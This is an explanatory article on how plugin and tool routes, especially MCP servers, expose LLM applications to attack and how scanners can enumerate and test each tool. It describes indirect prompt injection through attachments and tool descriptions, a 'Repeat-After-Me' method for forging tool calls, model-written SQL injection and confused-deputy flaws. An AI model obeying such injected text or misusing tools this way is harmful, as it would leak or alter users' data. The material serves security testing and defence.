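# Plugin and tool routes as entry points for attacks on LLM applications, and how scanners should cover them

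## What are plugins, tools and tool routes in an LLM application?

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. An LLM application is an ordinary program that collects what the user types, passes it to an LLM and shows the reply. The model alone cannot look up an order or send an email, so the application lets it call tools, which are functions in ordinary code, each with a name, a plain-language description and a list of arguments. A plugin is a package, often from a third party, that adds one or more tools to an application so its developers don't have to write them.

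Tools also change what an attacker stands to gain. Tricking a model that has tools may yield a customer's file or an email sent from the company's own address, rather than just bad text. The tool's code can also have flaws that have little to do with the model. In security testing, an entry point is any place where an attacker can put data into a system. A scanner (a program that searches for flaws automatically) that only types prompts into the chat window treats the whole application as a single entry point, and it may finish without triggering most of the tools.

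### How a tool call works

Take a customer-support assistant for an online shop. It has four tools:

| Tool | Arguments | What its code does |
|---|---|---|
| search_orders | query | looks up orders in the shop's database |
| fetch_page | url | downloads a web page, such as a courier's tracking page |
| read_attachment | path | opens a file that a customer has uploaded |
| send_email | to, subject, body | sends an email from the shop's address |

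Together they take six arguments, so there are six places where a value from outside can get into the shop's code.

Before the model answers anything, the application shows it a declaration of each tool. For search_orders the declaration might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "search_orders",
  "description": "Find a customer's orders by number or product",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
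    "properties": { "query": { "type": "string" } },
    "required": ["query"]
  }
}
```

The last part is the argument schema, written in JSON Schema, a standard notation for describing the structure of data. Here it requires only that every call include a query and that the query be a text string.

A customer now asks where order 48213 is. The model has the question and the four declarations in its context, meaning the text it reads before it produces the next words. Instead of an answer, it writes a structured call:

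```json
{ "name": "search_orders", "arguments": { "query": "48213" } }
```

The function has not run yet. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), the announcement of an early tool system, explains that a model can only emit text, and another process has to carry out the instructions in it. Here, the application does that. It reads the call, runs the function with the given argument and gets a result, perhaps a shipping date and a tracking link. It then calls the model again with the result added as a new message. PortSwigger's *Web LLM attacks* describes this loop step by step. The model may now answer the customer or write another call, such as one to fetch_page with the tracking link. The customer sees only the final reply and may not know that any functions ran, so PortSwigger recommends asking the user for confirmation before each call.

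The schema provides limited security. It only requires the path passed to read_attachment to be a string, so it accepts both the path of a customer's receipt and the path of the server's password file. Any check on which files the tool may open has to be in the tool's own code.

### From ChatGPT plugins to MCP

OpenAI launched plugins for ChatGPT in March 2023. A developer provided a web API (an interface through which programs send requests to a service) and a manifest, a small file with one description for people and another for the model. OpenAI's testers had already found that plugins without safeguards could carry out prompt injection and send spam. In November 2023, OpenAI introduced custom GPTs, which *Introducing GPTs* (2023) described as versions of ChatGPT that anyone could set up for a particular purpose. Their "actions" also call outside APIs. The creator supplies an OpenAPI schema,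 which lists the server to call, its endpoints and their parameters (OpenAI, *Configuring actions in GPTs*). The original plugins closed on April 9, 2024, according to the timeline in Drag's *What Happened to ChatGPT Plugins?*.

Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) on November 25, 2024. *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) presented it as one open standard to replace the custom connectors built for each data source. Before MCP, according to Oligo Security, applications usually ran tools inside their own code. MCP moved tools into separate programs that any compatible application can use.

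In October 2025, OpenAI introduced apps inside ChatGPT, with a development kit that extends the same standard, MCP (*Introducing apps in ChatGPT and the new Apps SDK*, 2025). OpenAI now also uses the word "plugin" in a new sense. In ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent, a plugin is a package that contains skills (folders of written instructions, sometimes with scripts), an MCP server, or both, according to OpenAI's *Plugin architecture*. OpenAI plans to retire most custom GPTs on December 11, 2026 and the rest in February 2027.

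On August 6, 2026, a group that includes Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI published Agent Plugins 1.0, an open standard for plugin packages. It lets developers "build a plugin once" and use it across compatible clients, according to GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026). The standard covers only the package format. In *Agent Plugins package your skills, tools, and more*, Hou, Wang and Blount (2026) state that it defines no permission model, no sandboxing and no check on where a package came from, and they defend the omission on the grounds that an IDE and a managed company platform need different rules. That seems reasonable for a file format, but it means that a package's validity is no evidence that it is safe. In ChatGPT, permissions stay with the connected account, and OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* specifies that a plugin can reach only content that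 the connection to that account allows.

The tool is the unit to count when testing, because one plugin can add twenty tools, or none if it contains only skills.

### The parts of MCP

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* defines three roles in MCP. The host is the LLM application, here the support assistant. An MCP server is a program that offers tools. For each server, the host creates a client, which handles the connection to that server.

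The client uses a server's tools mainly through two requests. The first, tools/list, returns a declaration of each tool the server has, in the form shown above for search_orders. The second, tools/call, sends a tool's name and arguments to the server, which runs the function and returns the result. The host collects the tools from all its servers into one registry for the model. Names can collide there, since two unrelated servers may each offer a tool named "search". The protocol's specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), advises hosts to distinguish such tools, for instance with a prefix for each server.

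Messages travel in one of two ways. A local server runs on the user's machine: the host starts it as a child process and exchanges messages over standard input and output, the plain text channels that every program has. This is the stdio transport. A remote server runs elsewhere and accepts requests over the web, through a transport with the name Streamable HTTP. (A revision of the protocol in July 2026 dropped the opening handshake and began to phase out an older network transport.)

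Padilla (2026) points out in *Exposed by Design*, a security survey of MCP servers on the public internet, that a local server runs under the user's identity and can reach the user's files, but nobody can contact it from another network. A remote server on a cloud platform is exposed to other networks, and the protocol makes authentication optional, so unless the developer adds access control, anyone on the internet can list the server's tools and call them.

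The shop's developers could write their four functions straight into the assistant or put them on an MCP server. Either way, the model would see the same declarations and the loop would run as before. But if the server were remote, other programs could also send it tools/call requests.

### Three routes

A tool route is a path by which outside data reaches a tool's code, or by which a tool's text reaches the model. The three routes are the direct call, the model-mediated call, and the return of descriptions and outputs to the model.

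In a direct call, someone sends the request to the tool with no model in between. An MCP server on a website is a web API, as PortSwigger's *MCP server vulnerabilities* stresses, and it accepts requests from any client that can send them. Padilla considers an attacker who works this way, an outsider without credentials who asks a public server for its list of tools and then calls them with whatever values seem promising. Against the shop, such an attacker would control the exact values of all six arguments. A local server is harder to reach, but a tester on the same machine can start it and write to its input just as a host would.

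A model-mediated call is one that the model makes after reading a prompt or other text. *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a system for finding and confirming flaws in MCP servers, assumes an attacker who never contacts the server and can only influence what the model reads, such as a chat message or a document it has to process for another task. For the attack to work, the model has to pick the vulnerable tool over similar ones and copy the attacker's value into the right argument without refusing or changing it. When an attack through the model fails, the tool's code may still be flawed, because the dangerous value may never have reached it. The model can also help the attacker by passing a value to a server that the attacker can't contact.

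Text also flows back into the model's context, including the descriptions that a server sends in reply to tools/list and the result of every call. The result of fetch_page contains whatever the owner of the web page wrote, and the result of read_attachment contains whatever the customer put in the file. Error messages can enter the context too, since the Model Context Protocol specification advises clients to pass a tool's execution errors to the model so that it can correct its call and try again. Padilla traces several kinds of weakness to the way the model reads descriptions and other server content as trusted context and then writes arguments for code to run.

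The MCP specification requires servers to validate their inputs and sanitize their outputs, and it recommends that clients validate results before passing them to the model. But developers can fail to follow the specification, and Sun and colleagues note that MCP fixes the format of a call without enforcing that a tool's description matches what its code does.

### Weaknesses along the routes

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when the text arrives in a document, a web page or a tool's output. If a customer's attachment contains instructions and the assistant obeys them, that is an indirect prompt injection through read_attachment, and the assistant could then call send_email.

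Other weaknesses lie in the tool's code, and each involves a sink, an operation that is dangerous when it receives attacker-controlled data.

- Command injection: an argument becomes part of an operating-system command, and the attacker's text runs as a command. The tool read_attachment would have this flaw if it pasted the path into a command line to convert the file.
- SQL injection: an argument changes the logic of a database query (SQL is the usual language for these). This is the obvious worry for search_orders. Akamai warns of the same danger where the model writes the whole query and the system runs it unchecked.
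- Path traversal: a file path leads out of the folder that the tool should stay in, as when read_attachment opens the password file.
- Server-side request forgery (SSRF): an argument makes the server send a request to an address of the attacker's choosing, often an internal one that outsiders cannot reach. Here the candidate is fetch_page.

The fourth tool, send_email, fits none of these well. It can do harm even when all three of its values are ordinary, if the body contains one customer's data and the address belongs to someone else.

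Reaching a sink is not a flaw by itself. fetch_page is meant to send requests, and Sun and colleagues exclude from their count any tool whose stated purpose is to run commands. A scanner therefore needs an oracle, a rule for deciding whether a test has exposed a flaw. For fetch_page, the rule might be that a request arrives at an internal address that the tester set up and the tool has no legitimate reason to contact. VIPER-MCP instead places its oracle inside the server, where it monitors the dangerous functions and records whether the attacker's input reaches them.

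### Static and dynamic scanning

A static scanner reads only code or metadata, while a dynamic scanner runs the target and observes its behaviour. For example, Sun and colleagues found a flaw in the file-writing tool of Bytebot, an open-source agent that operates a computer. Nothing in the tool's description suggests a problem, but the code passes the path argument unchecked into a shell command that runs with full administrator rights inside the program's container. A static scanner that reads only descriptions would miss this flaw. One that reads the code can trace the argument to the shell command and raise an alert. Someone has to run the server to confirm that an attacker's value reaches the command intact and that the command runs.

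Static scanning misses whatever exists only in the running system. Padilla argues that source code and registry entries can't show whether a live server enforces its access controls or how its operator has configured it, and the live version may differ from the published one. Many systems combine static and dynamic testing. Padilla's own scanner, Corvus, has 13 static test modules and 21 dynamic ones, while VIPER-MCP traces paths through the code first and then sends prompts through a model to a running copy of the server. Padilla's comparison of earlier work lists VIPER-MCP as having no dynamic testing, which seems to contradict how it works, although it did not test servers that were live on the internet.

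A dynamic scanner has the opposite blind spot, since it examines only the code that its tests run. Sun and colleagues report that dynamic scanners without access to the code often fail to trigger the right tool, or stop before reaching the sink. A clean result therefore means little without a figure for coverage, the share of a stated set (tools, arguments, routes or combinations) that the scan tested. If a scan of the shop's assistant called only search_orders and fetch_page and found nothing, it would have covered two of the four tools and two of the six arguments, and left read_attachment and send_email untested.

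## Why does each added tool give attackers more ways in?

A scan that tried hostile values in all six of the shop's arguments would still leave much untested. An attacker can often reach the same tool by more than one route, and can use what one tool returns to influence a call to another. Every added tool therefore enlarges the attack surface, meaning everything in a system that an attacker could try to use. How much a tool adds depends on who writes the arguments, whose permissions it uses, who else can call it, where its text ends up and which other tools are present.

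### Arguments that come from a model

Most web developers know not to paste the contents of a web form straight into a database query. A value from the model needs the same care, because the model wrote it after reading a customer's message, and a hostile customer may in effect have chosen it. The value looks safer than form contents because it arrives in a well-formed call from the developers' own application.

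Sometimes an attacker can exploit a tool just by asking the chatbot to use it. Invicti's *When your AI chatbot does more than chat* describes a basic demonstration chatbot that has a tool for running Python code. A tester asked it to use the tool to print the current directory, and the code ran on the server. The example shows how easy the attack can be, but it comes from a demonstration by a company that sells a scanner for such flaws, so it isn't evidence of how common the attack is.

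*ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel et al., 2026) describes a more general method called Repeat-After-Me. The attacker writes a complete tool call in the format that the application expects from its model, then asks the model to repeat it. The application cannot distinguish the copy from a call that the model generated on its own, so it runs the tool. The method worked on all six agent frameworks tested, including LangGraph and CrewAI. The model still has to comply with the request to repeat the text, but the argument schema is then no obstacle, because the attacker wrote the call to match it.

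What happens next depends on the tool's code, which ToFu tests. ToFu is a fuzzer, meaning a program that sends a target large numbers of varied inputs. It uses the tool's own description as the standard for correct behaviour. If the description says the tool opens files within a workspace, ToFu tries paths outside it and checks whether the tool opens them anyway. Ananto and colleagues ran ToFu on 273 open-source MCP servers with 3,405 tools and verified bugs in 343 tools on 118 servers, which is about one tool in ten but 43% of the servers. Their result covers only the tools' code, and they leave for separate testing whether an attacker could get the hostile value past a particular model.

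### The confused deputy

A tool usually acts with the application's permissions, not the user's. When search_orders sends a query, the database checks the permissions of the shop's account, and the customer's identity has no effect unless the developers included it in the query. If the shop's account can read every order, a customer can try other people's order numbers. A filter for suspicious characters wouldn't stop this, because each value would be an ordinary number.

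Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when a user with less authority than the program can get it to misuse that authority. *MCP as the New Attack Surface* (Trent, 2026) applies the term to MCP tools that take paths, URLs, commands or SQL and act on them with the server's credentials.

Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2023) gave an early and thorough demonstration in *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*. They built a job-listing website with a chatbot, using Langchain, a framework that connects models to databases and other software. For each question, the model wrote an SQL query, Langchain ran it, and the model turned the result into an answer. The attacker was an ordinary visitor with a browser, but the chatbot's database connection could read and change every table.

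Pedro and colleagues tried seven attacks on a chatbot that ran on GPT-3.5, repeating each one 30 times. With Langchain's standard instructions to the model, a visitor could delete a table, change another user's phone number or read out the whole table of users, and all three worked every time. When the researchers added instructions that restricted what the model could query, two other attacks got around them, again every time. In the last two attacks, the attacker stored text in a database record without ever addressing the chatbot, which acted on the text when somebody else asked a question. The lowest success rate was 60%, for an attack that manipulated the chatbot's answers, and only in a version of the chatbot that could run several queries per question.

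These rates can't be used to estimate the risk to a current chatbot, because the models date from 2023 and the researchers chose the database permissions themselves. But *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) describes the same danger: an outsider with no access to the database makes a request in plain language, and the model translates it into SQL that runs with the chatbot's full permissions.

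Pedro and colleagues propose four defences: reducing the database account's permissions, rewriting each query before it runs, having a second model check it, and loading the user's data into the prompt in advance so that no query is needed. Reducing permissions has an advantage over the others because it works whatever the model writes. For example, an account without permission to delete tables can't delete them. The shop would also need its assistant to take the customer's identity from the login session, never from the model, and search_orders to return only that customer's orders.

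### Calls that skip the model

Direct calls to a remote MCP server bypass the model, and many public servers don't authenticate callers. PortSwigger also warns that a server might leave a tool off the list it shows some users but still run the tool when they call it.

Langflow, an open-source program for building AI agents and workflows, can offer those workflows to other applications as MCP tools. On October 28, 2026, IBM, which receives the vulnerability reports for Langflow, published a bulletin on four flaws that affect every release from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8. According to The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026), two of them score 9.8 out of 10 for severity and require no account. One lets an attacker bypass authentication, and the other lets an attacker run code on the server. IBM describes the second as "unauthenticated remote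 code execution exploitable through model context protocol tool enumeration". Tool enumeration is the seemingly harmless request for a list of tools.

Part of the problem was Langflow's automatic login, which signed visitors in as superusers without a password. It was on by default, although a note in the code warned that only development environments should use it. Version 1.13.0 fixes the four flaws and turns automatic login off. Metasploit, a public toolkit for testing attacks, already has a module that connects to a Langflow server's MCP endpoint without credentials and lists its tools, but does nothing further. In Trent's reconstruction of the rest of the attack, an attacker with a superuser session uses the MCP tools to create a workflow that contains Python code, and Langflow runs it. That is plausible, but it goes further than the wording that The Hacker News quotes from IBM, and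 the bulletin leaves open whether servers with automatic login turned off are also vulnerable. At the end of October, the US government's catalog of flaws that attackers are known to exploit included six older Langflow flaws but neither of the critical ones.

IBM had explained a similar failure in more detail two months earlier, in *Langflow is affected by multiple authentication bypass, path traversal, authorization*, a bulletin of August 21, 2026. It affected servers with an optional component named MCP Composer. The function that decided which callers needed a key did not cover the default setting, "none", so Langflow treated callers without credentials as the system's superuser. This is a confused deputy with no model involved, because the server carries out an anonymous stranger's request with its highest permissions. IBM describes the flaw as an incomplete fix of an earlier one. Another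 IBM bulletin, *Langflow is affected by security vulnerabilities in Model Context Protocol features*, lists weak checks on commands and configuration among the causes of other flaws.

Connecting to a tool server can also put the user's own computer at risk. Many LLM applications could at first connect only to local MCP servers, and the program mcp-remote lets them use remote ones. If a remote server requires a login, it sends the address of its login page, which mcp-remote opens in a browser. JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) explains that a malicious server could send a crafted address instead. On Windows, mcp-remote passed the address to PowerShell, the system's command shell, which would run a command hidden inside it. On macOS and Linux, the attacker could start programs but had less control over what they did.

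The flaw is CVE-2025-6514. JFrog's *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (2025), the formal advisory, gives it a severity of 9.6 and lists versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 as affected. Version 0.1.16 fixes it. Even with a trustworthy server, an attacker on the same local network could alter the reply if the connection was unencrypted. The attack took place while the connection was being set up, so the user didn't have to call a tool or type a prompt. A scanner that tests only tool arguments would miss both this flaw and Langflow's broken login.

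### Text from tools, and tools in combination

Even a tool that nobody uses can do harm. Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) shows that the client adds a tool's full description to the model's context as soon as it connects to the server, and that a hostile description can change how the model uses other tools.

Tools also affect one another. Ananto and colleagues list the outputs of other tools among the sources an attacker can use to influence a tool's arguments. An attacker can misuse the shop's read_attachment and send_email together in this way, even if neither tool's code has bugs.

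### How many test points does the shop have?

A test point is any argument, text or combination of tools that needs its own test. Each of the shop's six arguments needs one test by direct call and another through the model, which makes 12. The four descriptions and four outputs add 8 more. Each tool's output might also influence a call to any of the other three, which gives 12 ordered pairs. The order matters because a web page that leads to an email is a different attack from the reverse.

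Now suppose that the developers add a fifth tool, track_parcel, whose only argument is a tracking number.

| What needs a test | Four tools, six arguments | Five tools, seven arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments, by direct call and through the model | 12 | 14 |
| Descriptions and outputs | 8 | 10 |
| Ordered pairs of tools | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 32 | 44 |

One more argument has added 12 test points, 8 of them pairs. In general, an application with *n* tools and *a* arguments has

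2*a* + 2*n* + *n*(*n* − 1)

test points. The last term soon outgrows the others. If the shop had instead installed a plugin with twenty tools of one argument each, the total would have risen from 32 to 652, and 552 of those would be pairs.

The figure for pairs is an upper bound, since many tools can't be linked. If send_email returns only a fixed confirmation, an attacker can't use its output to influence another tool, so the three pairs that begin with it don't count. The application may also forbid certain sequences. The total would grow if it included longer chains and the connection and login mechanisms, where mcp-remote and Langflow failed. It would also grow if two routes led to the same argument, such as a chat message and an uploaded file that both influence the same email. The count is a rough guide to the amount of testing, and is mainly useful for showing how quickly that amount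 grows.

A scanner that tests only the chat box treats all 32 test points as one entry point. Unless it records the tool calls, nobody can tell which test points its prompts reached.

### From plugin studies to OWASP's lists

Researchers identified much of this risk within months of the launch of ChatGPT plugins. In *LLM Platform Security*, Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner (2023) examined 268 plugins that were in OpenAI's store on June 6, 2023. They first worked out how plugins, users and the platform could each attack the others. Then they read every plugin's manifest and API specification, and where an attack looked possible, they installed the plugin and tested the suspect feature in ChatGPT. They found numerous plugins with the potential for such attacks, but did not observe any plugin carrying one out. They also note that a risky feature could just as well come from a bug or a poorly defined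 interface.

OpenAI's rules at the time included a requirement that plugins ask for confirmation before making requests that might alter a user's data. OpenAI also said it would remove any plugin that changed after review. Iqbal and colleagues judged the rules insufficient and found signs that OpenAI did not fully enforce them. They started from the assumption that platforms should not trust plugins by default, since third parties write them, and this assumption still holds.

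In 2024, Liu, Deng and colleagues presented LLMSmith, which searches the code of frameworks for LLM applications for paths that lead from a user's prompt to a function that runs code. The researchers then tried such attacks on working applications. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) collects 41 flaws that an attacker can exploit only with a model's involvement. In 20 of them, the application runs code or evaluates an expression that the model wrote. One was in Langroid, a framework for building agents, where an attacker could get the agent to put a malicious expression into a query plan and possibly take over the host.

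The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes ranked lists of security risks, released its first list for LLM applications in 2023. It included "insecure plugin design", for plugins that accept unchecked input or lack access control, and "excessive agency", for applications that let a model do too much. The 2025 edition dropped the plugin entry but kept excessive agency, which it attributes to too many functions, too many permissions and too little human approval. OWASP has since produced separate lists for AI agents and for MCP, with entries for tool misuse and poisoned tool descriptions. Across these lists, the emphasis has shifted from the plugin's code towards what the application allows the tool to do.

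Beretta, Carlock and Pease note in an article for the software company Elastic that many of these vulnerabilities also apply to tools outside MCP, so the move to MCP did not create them.

### Do permissions matter more than numbers?

One can reasonably object to counting tools, because the danger of a tool depends on what it lets an attacker do. If the developers made track_parcel require a login, accept only a twelve-digit number, look up only the customer's own parcels and return one of five fixed phrases, it would still add 12 test points, but an attacker could do almost nothing with it. A single tool that runs any command it receives would be far more dangerous than fifty tools like that. In the experiment by Pedro and colleagues, one database connection with full permissions was enough to lose the whole database.

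The available figures partly support the objection. The bugs that Ananto and colleagues found were concentrated in 118 servers, which had about three faulty tools each, while the other 155 had no verified bug. They also count 253 bugs across the 343 faulty tools, so some bugs must lie in code that several tools share. Adding a tool to such a server may only add another way to reach the same bug. The developers' care seems to matter more than the number of tools they write.

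A review by Ma and colleagues appears to offer stronger support than it does. Of the 2,888 known vulnerabilities they reviewed in 230 open-source AI components, only 41 needed a model for the attack to work, and only 7 of those attacks relied on the model choosing a tool or writing its arguments. But the 41 exclude flaws in a tool's code that an attacker can exploit by calling the tool directly, even though adding the tool also added that way in. The researchers also left out any case where the evidence was thin. The flaws that did involve a model tended to be serious, with 51% rated critical, the highest severity rating.

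Permissions seem to be a better guide than the number of tools to how much damage an attack could do. The number still matters, because permissions combine in ways that someone reviewing one tool at a time will miss. Looking up orders and sending email are each modest permissions, but an assistant with both can send one customer's order history to another. The simplest fix is to restrict a permission. If send_email could write only to the logged-in customer's address, an attacker could no longer use it to send other people's data to an address of their choice, whichever tool the data came from.

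This suggests that a team that can't test all 32 points at once could start with the tools that can send, change or delete something, and with the pairs that end in one of those tools. A tool like the strict version of track_parcel could wait, provided somebody has checked that the running server refuses everything except a twelve-digit number.

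## How does a scanner find the tools and treat each one as an entry point?

A scanner can't test any of the shop's 32 test points until it has identified the four tools and their arguments. Web scanners deal with the same problem by following a site's links and recording every form field and URL parameter, then testing each one separately. But no page links to fetch_page, and the tool may not run during a scan unless somebody asks the assistant about a parcel.

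### A record for each tool

To treat a tool as an entry point, a scanner keeps a record of it, with a separate entry for each argument on each route. An entry contains the permissions behind the call, the test inputs, the oracle and the result. fetch_page has only one argument, so its record might look like this after a first scan:

| fetch_page, argument url | Direct call | Model-mediated call |
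|---|---|---|
| Source of the value | the scanner | the model, after reading a customer's message |
| Permissions | the tool's own network access, which includes the shop's internal network | the same |
| Test inputs | a courier's tracking page, then the address of an internal test server | messages that ask the assistant to check a parcel at each of those addresses |
| Oracle | the test server logs a request containing this test's code | the same, plus a log entry showing that fetch_page ran |
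| Result | flaw confirmed | not reached: the model fetched the courier's page but refused the internal address |

The courier's page is a control. If the tool can't fetch even that, the lack of a request at the test server means nothing.

The result field needs more options than "flaw" and "no flaw". In the model-mediated test, the internal address never reached the tool, but a differently worded message might still get it there. The tool's description and output need separate entries.

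Some scanners keep much coarser records. Petrel, Padilla's program for finding MCP servers on the internet, produces one record per server. Each record holds the server's address, transport and type of login, the names and descriptions of its tools, and a priority score from 0 to 100. That is enough to decide which servers to test first, but the record has no field for the result of testing a particular argument.

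### Ways of finding tools

If the application uses MCP, the scanner can send the server a tools/list request. The open-source web scanner ZAP (2026) gained this ability in May. It lists the tools and sends one realistic request to each, with generated values for text arguments where possible. ZAP adds these requests to its map of the site and can then attack the arguments as it would attack form fields. It starts with MCP's opening handshake, which the July 2026 revision of the protocol dropped, so scanners that depend on the handshake may need an update to test servers that support only the new revision. A tools/list request also can't find tools that developers wrote directly into the application, because those tools aren't on an MCP server.

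A scanner can find those built-in tools in the source code, where developers have to register each function with the model. Schneider's *Building a Security Scanner for LLM Apps* describes a code scanner from Promptfoo, which makes testing software for LLM applications. It reviews each proposed code change and traces where the model's input comes from, where its output goes and which tools and permissions it has. Reading code also has gaps, because a tool that runs on another company's server has no code in the repository, and a registered tool may be switched off in the live system.

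Permissions are also often set outside the code. One of Schneider's test cases was a feature of LlamaIndex, a framework for connecting models to data, that ran whatever SQL the model wrote. The scanner detected the problem but didn't report it, since many teams rely on the database's own permissions to limit such queries. When Schneider added an instruction not to assume that such limits exist, the scanner reported it. Which result is right for a given application depends on the permissions of its live database account, which someone would have to check.

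A scanner can also watch the traffic between a browser and the application while it crawls the site. According to Escape's *LLM Security Testing (DAST)*, the company's commercial scanner looks for streamed replies, data in the formats that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use, and addresses such as /chat. It also searches the site's JavaScript for libraries that call models. But it attacks an endpoint only after detecting live traffic to it, so it doesn't test a chat window that the crawler never opened.

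The scanner can find the chat endpoint from browser traffic, but usually not the tools, because the tool calls happen on the shop's own systems. To learn about the tools, the scanner has to ask the assistant.

A scanner can sometimes find an application's tools just by asking the model. When a tester asked Invicti's demonstration chatbot which tools it could use, it listed a calculator, a Python executor, a web browser and a Slack notifier. It gave their parameters in reply to a second question. Escape automates this with five kinds of question and reports an exposure if the reply contains text that looks like a tool's schema. However, this checks only the form of the reply, and a model may leave out a tool or invent one. The scanner should treat each listed tool as unconfirmed until it has made that tool run.

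A scanner can find local servers in the configuration files on the user's computer. Anthropic's desktop application keeps its list in a file named claude_desktop_config.json, and the example in Promptfoo's *MCP Server* shows that each entry includes the command that starts the server. The entries don't identify the server's tools, so the scanner has to start each server and request its list of tools. Starting a server runs its code, so an unfamiliar server should run on an isolated machine. Other applications have their own configuration files, so a scanner that reads only Anthropic's would miss a server that the user had added to the code editor Cursor.

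### Hidden, login-only and role-dependent tools

A server may run tools that it doesn't list. A tester with access to the source code can look these up, but an outsider can only guess their names. Guessing might find a tool called delete_user but would probably miss one with an unusual name. *MCP Server Scanner* (Hendy) describes an extension for Burp Suite, PortSwigger's toolkit for testing websites, that makes similar guesses at the protocol's methods, the kinds of request that a server accepts.

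Invicti's *LLM-based app vulnerability testing* warns that a scan without findings may mean the scanner never reached the LLM interface, for instance because the interface loads only after the user logs in. Invicti advises customers to check the scan's activity log for conversational requests to the model. This is a sensible check, but it shows only that the scanner reached the chat window, not that any of the tools behind it ran.

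Most of these scanners can log in if the tester supplies credentials. ZAP can send a security key with its requests, and the Burp extension also supports OAuth 2.1, a standard that lets a program act for a user without the user's password.

Even a scanner with a valid account may see only some of the tools. Bureau Veritas' *The Security Risks of MCP Servers* sensibly recommends that a server restrict the list of tools according to the user's permission level, so there may be no single account that sees them all. If the shop added a refund_order tool for its staff, a scan with a customer's account would still find only four tools. If it tested all four, it would report full coverage even though it had missed refund_order.

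The remedy is to scan once for each role and compare the lists. The scanner can also take refund_order from the staff list and try calling it from the customer's account. If the server hides the tool from customers but still runs it when one of them calls it, the shop has a serious flaw that the lists alone would not reveal.

### Petrel's search for public servers

A company usually knows the address of its own application but may not know the address of every MCP server its staff have set up. A researcher surveying the whole internet has no list of addresses, and MCP servers have no standard port or central directory. In Padilla's July 2026 study, a program called Petrel finds the servers and passes them to Corvus, which tests them.

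Petrel collects candidate addresses from eleven sources:

- the public log of website certificates at crt.sh, which it searches for names containing "mcp"
- the code-hosting sites GitHub and Hugging Face
- the package registries npm and PyPI
- three directories of MCP servers, namely Smithery, glama.ai and pulsemcp.com
- Censys, FOFA and Shodan, which scan the internet and let users search the results.

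Petrel then sends each candidate the handshake request. It counts a server as confirmed if the reply is valid and includes the server's protocol version and capabilities. For the older network transport, Petrel first opens the event stream, then completes the handshake at the address the server provides.

Most candidates fail this check. The four runs, between July 15 and July 24, confirmed 72, 140, 464 and 296 servers. The last run had the most candidates, 4,110, but the third had the best result, confirming about 12% of its 3,948 candidates. Padilla had 640 servers after removing duplicates. Many disappeared between runs, so no single run could have found them all.

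Censys alone detected about 21,000 public MCP endpoints in May 2026. Petrel's 640 are about 3% of that number, but this percentage doesn't measure Petrel's coverage of public servers, because the Censys count was two months older and includes servers on unusual ports and with self-signed certificates, which are harder to find through the other sources. Petrel also took no more than 500 results from each Censys query. Still, the comparison shows that the 640 are far from a complete census, and Padilla presents them as a lower bound.

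The study reports that 380 of the 414 tested servers lacked OAuth, but this figure probably overstates the problem among public servers in general. Petrel does not confirm servers that demand credentials before the handshake, and Padilla tested only servers that were reachable without authentication. The method therefore excluded many of the servers most likely to have OAuth.

Petrel cannot detect local servers, because they have no web address, need no certificate and don't answer requests from the network. It does search npm, where developers publish many local servers as packages, but it looks there for links to hosted endpoints. A package also doesn't show whose computers it is running on. Padilla acknowledges that local servers may be the majority of MCP servers in use. To find them, a company would have to search the configuration files on its own machines.

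Some remote servers are out of reach too. For example, OpenAI lets developers connect a private MCP server to its products through a tunnel, without exposing the server to the public internet.

### From one chat endpoint to a list of tools

Early LLM scanners tested a much narrower target. Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, compared four of them: garak, Giskard, PyRIT and CyberSecEval. In all four, one component sends hostile prompts to a model and another judges the replies. The researchers ran about 5,000 prompts against four models and sorted the attacks into five categories, such as jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's restrictions) and requests for harmful code. None of the categories concerned tool calls. The judging was also unreliable, with error rates in detecting successful attacks as high as 37%.

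Those were versions from the second half of 2024. Several scanners now deal with tools explicitly, but they get their lists from different places:

| Scanner | Source of its list of tools | How it reaches them |
|---|---|---|
| garak | a file from the tester, or the assistant's answer | prompts |
| PyRIT | functions that the tester registers | prompts |
| Promptfoo | an MCP server that the tester names | direct calls or prompts |
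| ZAP | the MCP server's list | direct calls |
| Burp's MCP extension | the MCP server's list | direct calls |
| Invicti | the assistant's answers | prompts |
| Escape | the assistant's answers | prompts |

Among the prompt-based scanners, garak has come closest to treating each tool as an entry point. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* reports more than 190 probes, each of which tries to provoke a particular kind of failure. One probe, agent_breaker, attacks the tools one at a time. For each tool, a second model looks for weaknesses and writes an attack prompt. If the attack fails, the second model reads the earlier attempts and tries again in a new conversation. The default limit is five attempts per tool (garak's reference documentation gives the settings), or 20 for the shop's four tools.

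But agent_breaker is off by default. Someone who runs garak on the shop's assistant with the standard settings will run many other probes, but none that tests each tool in turn. The file that describes the target also has fields only for each tool's name and description, not its arguments. So the probe might make five attempts on send_email without ever trying a hostile value in the subject line.

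PyRIT, Microsoft's toolkit, runs a scenario, which is a package of attacks, data and scoring rules, against a target such as a model endpoint (Microsoft's *PyRIT Scanner*). The target can also be a complete application, which PyRIT can reach over the web or by operating a browser (Microsoft's *PyRIT*). PyRIT does not look for the tools itself in any of these cases. Microsoft's *OpenAI Responses Target* shows how a tester can register a function by hand, such as a weather function that always returns "Sunny", so that PyRIT runs it whenever the model calls it.

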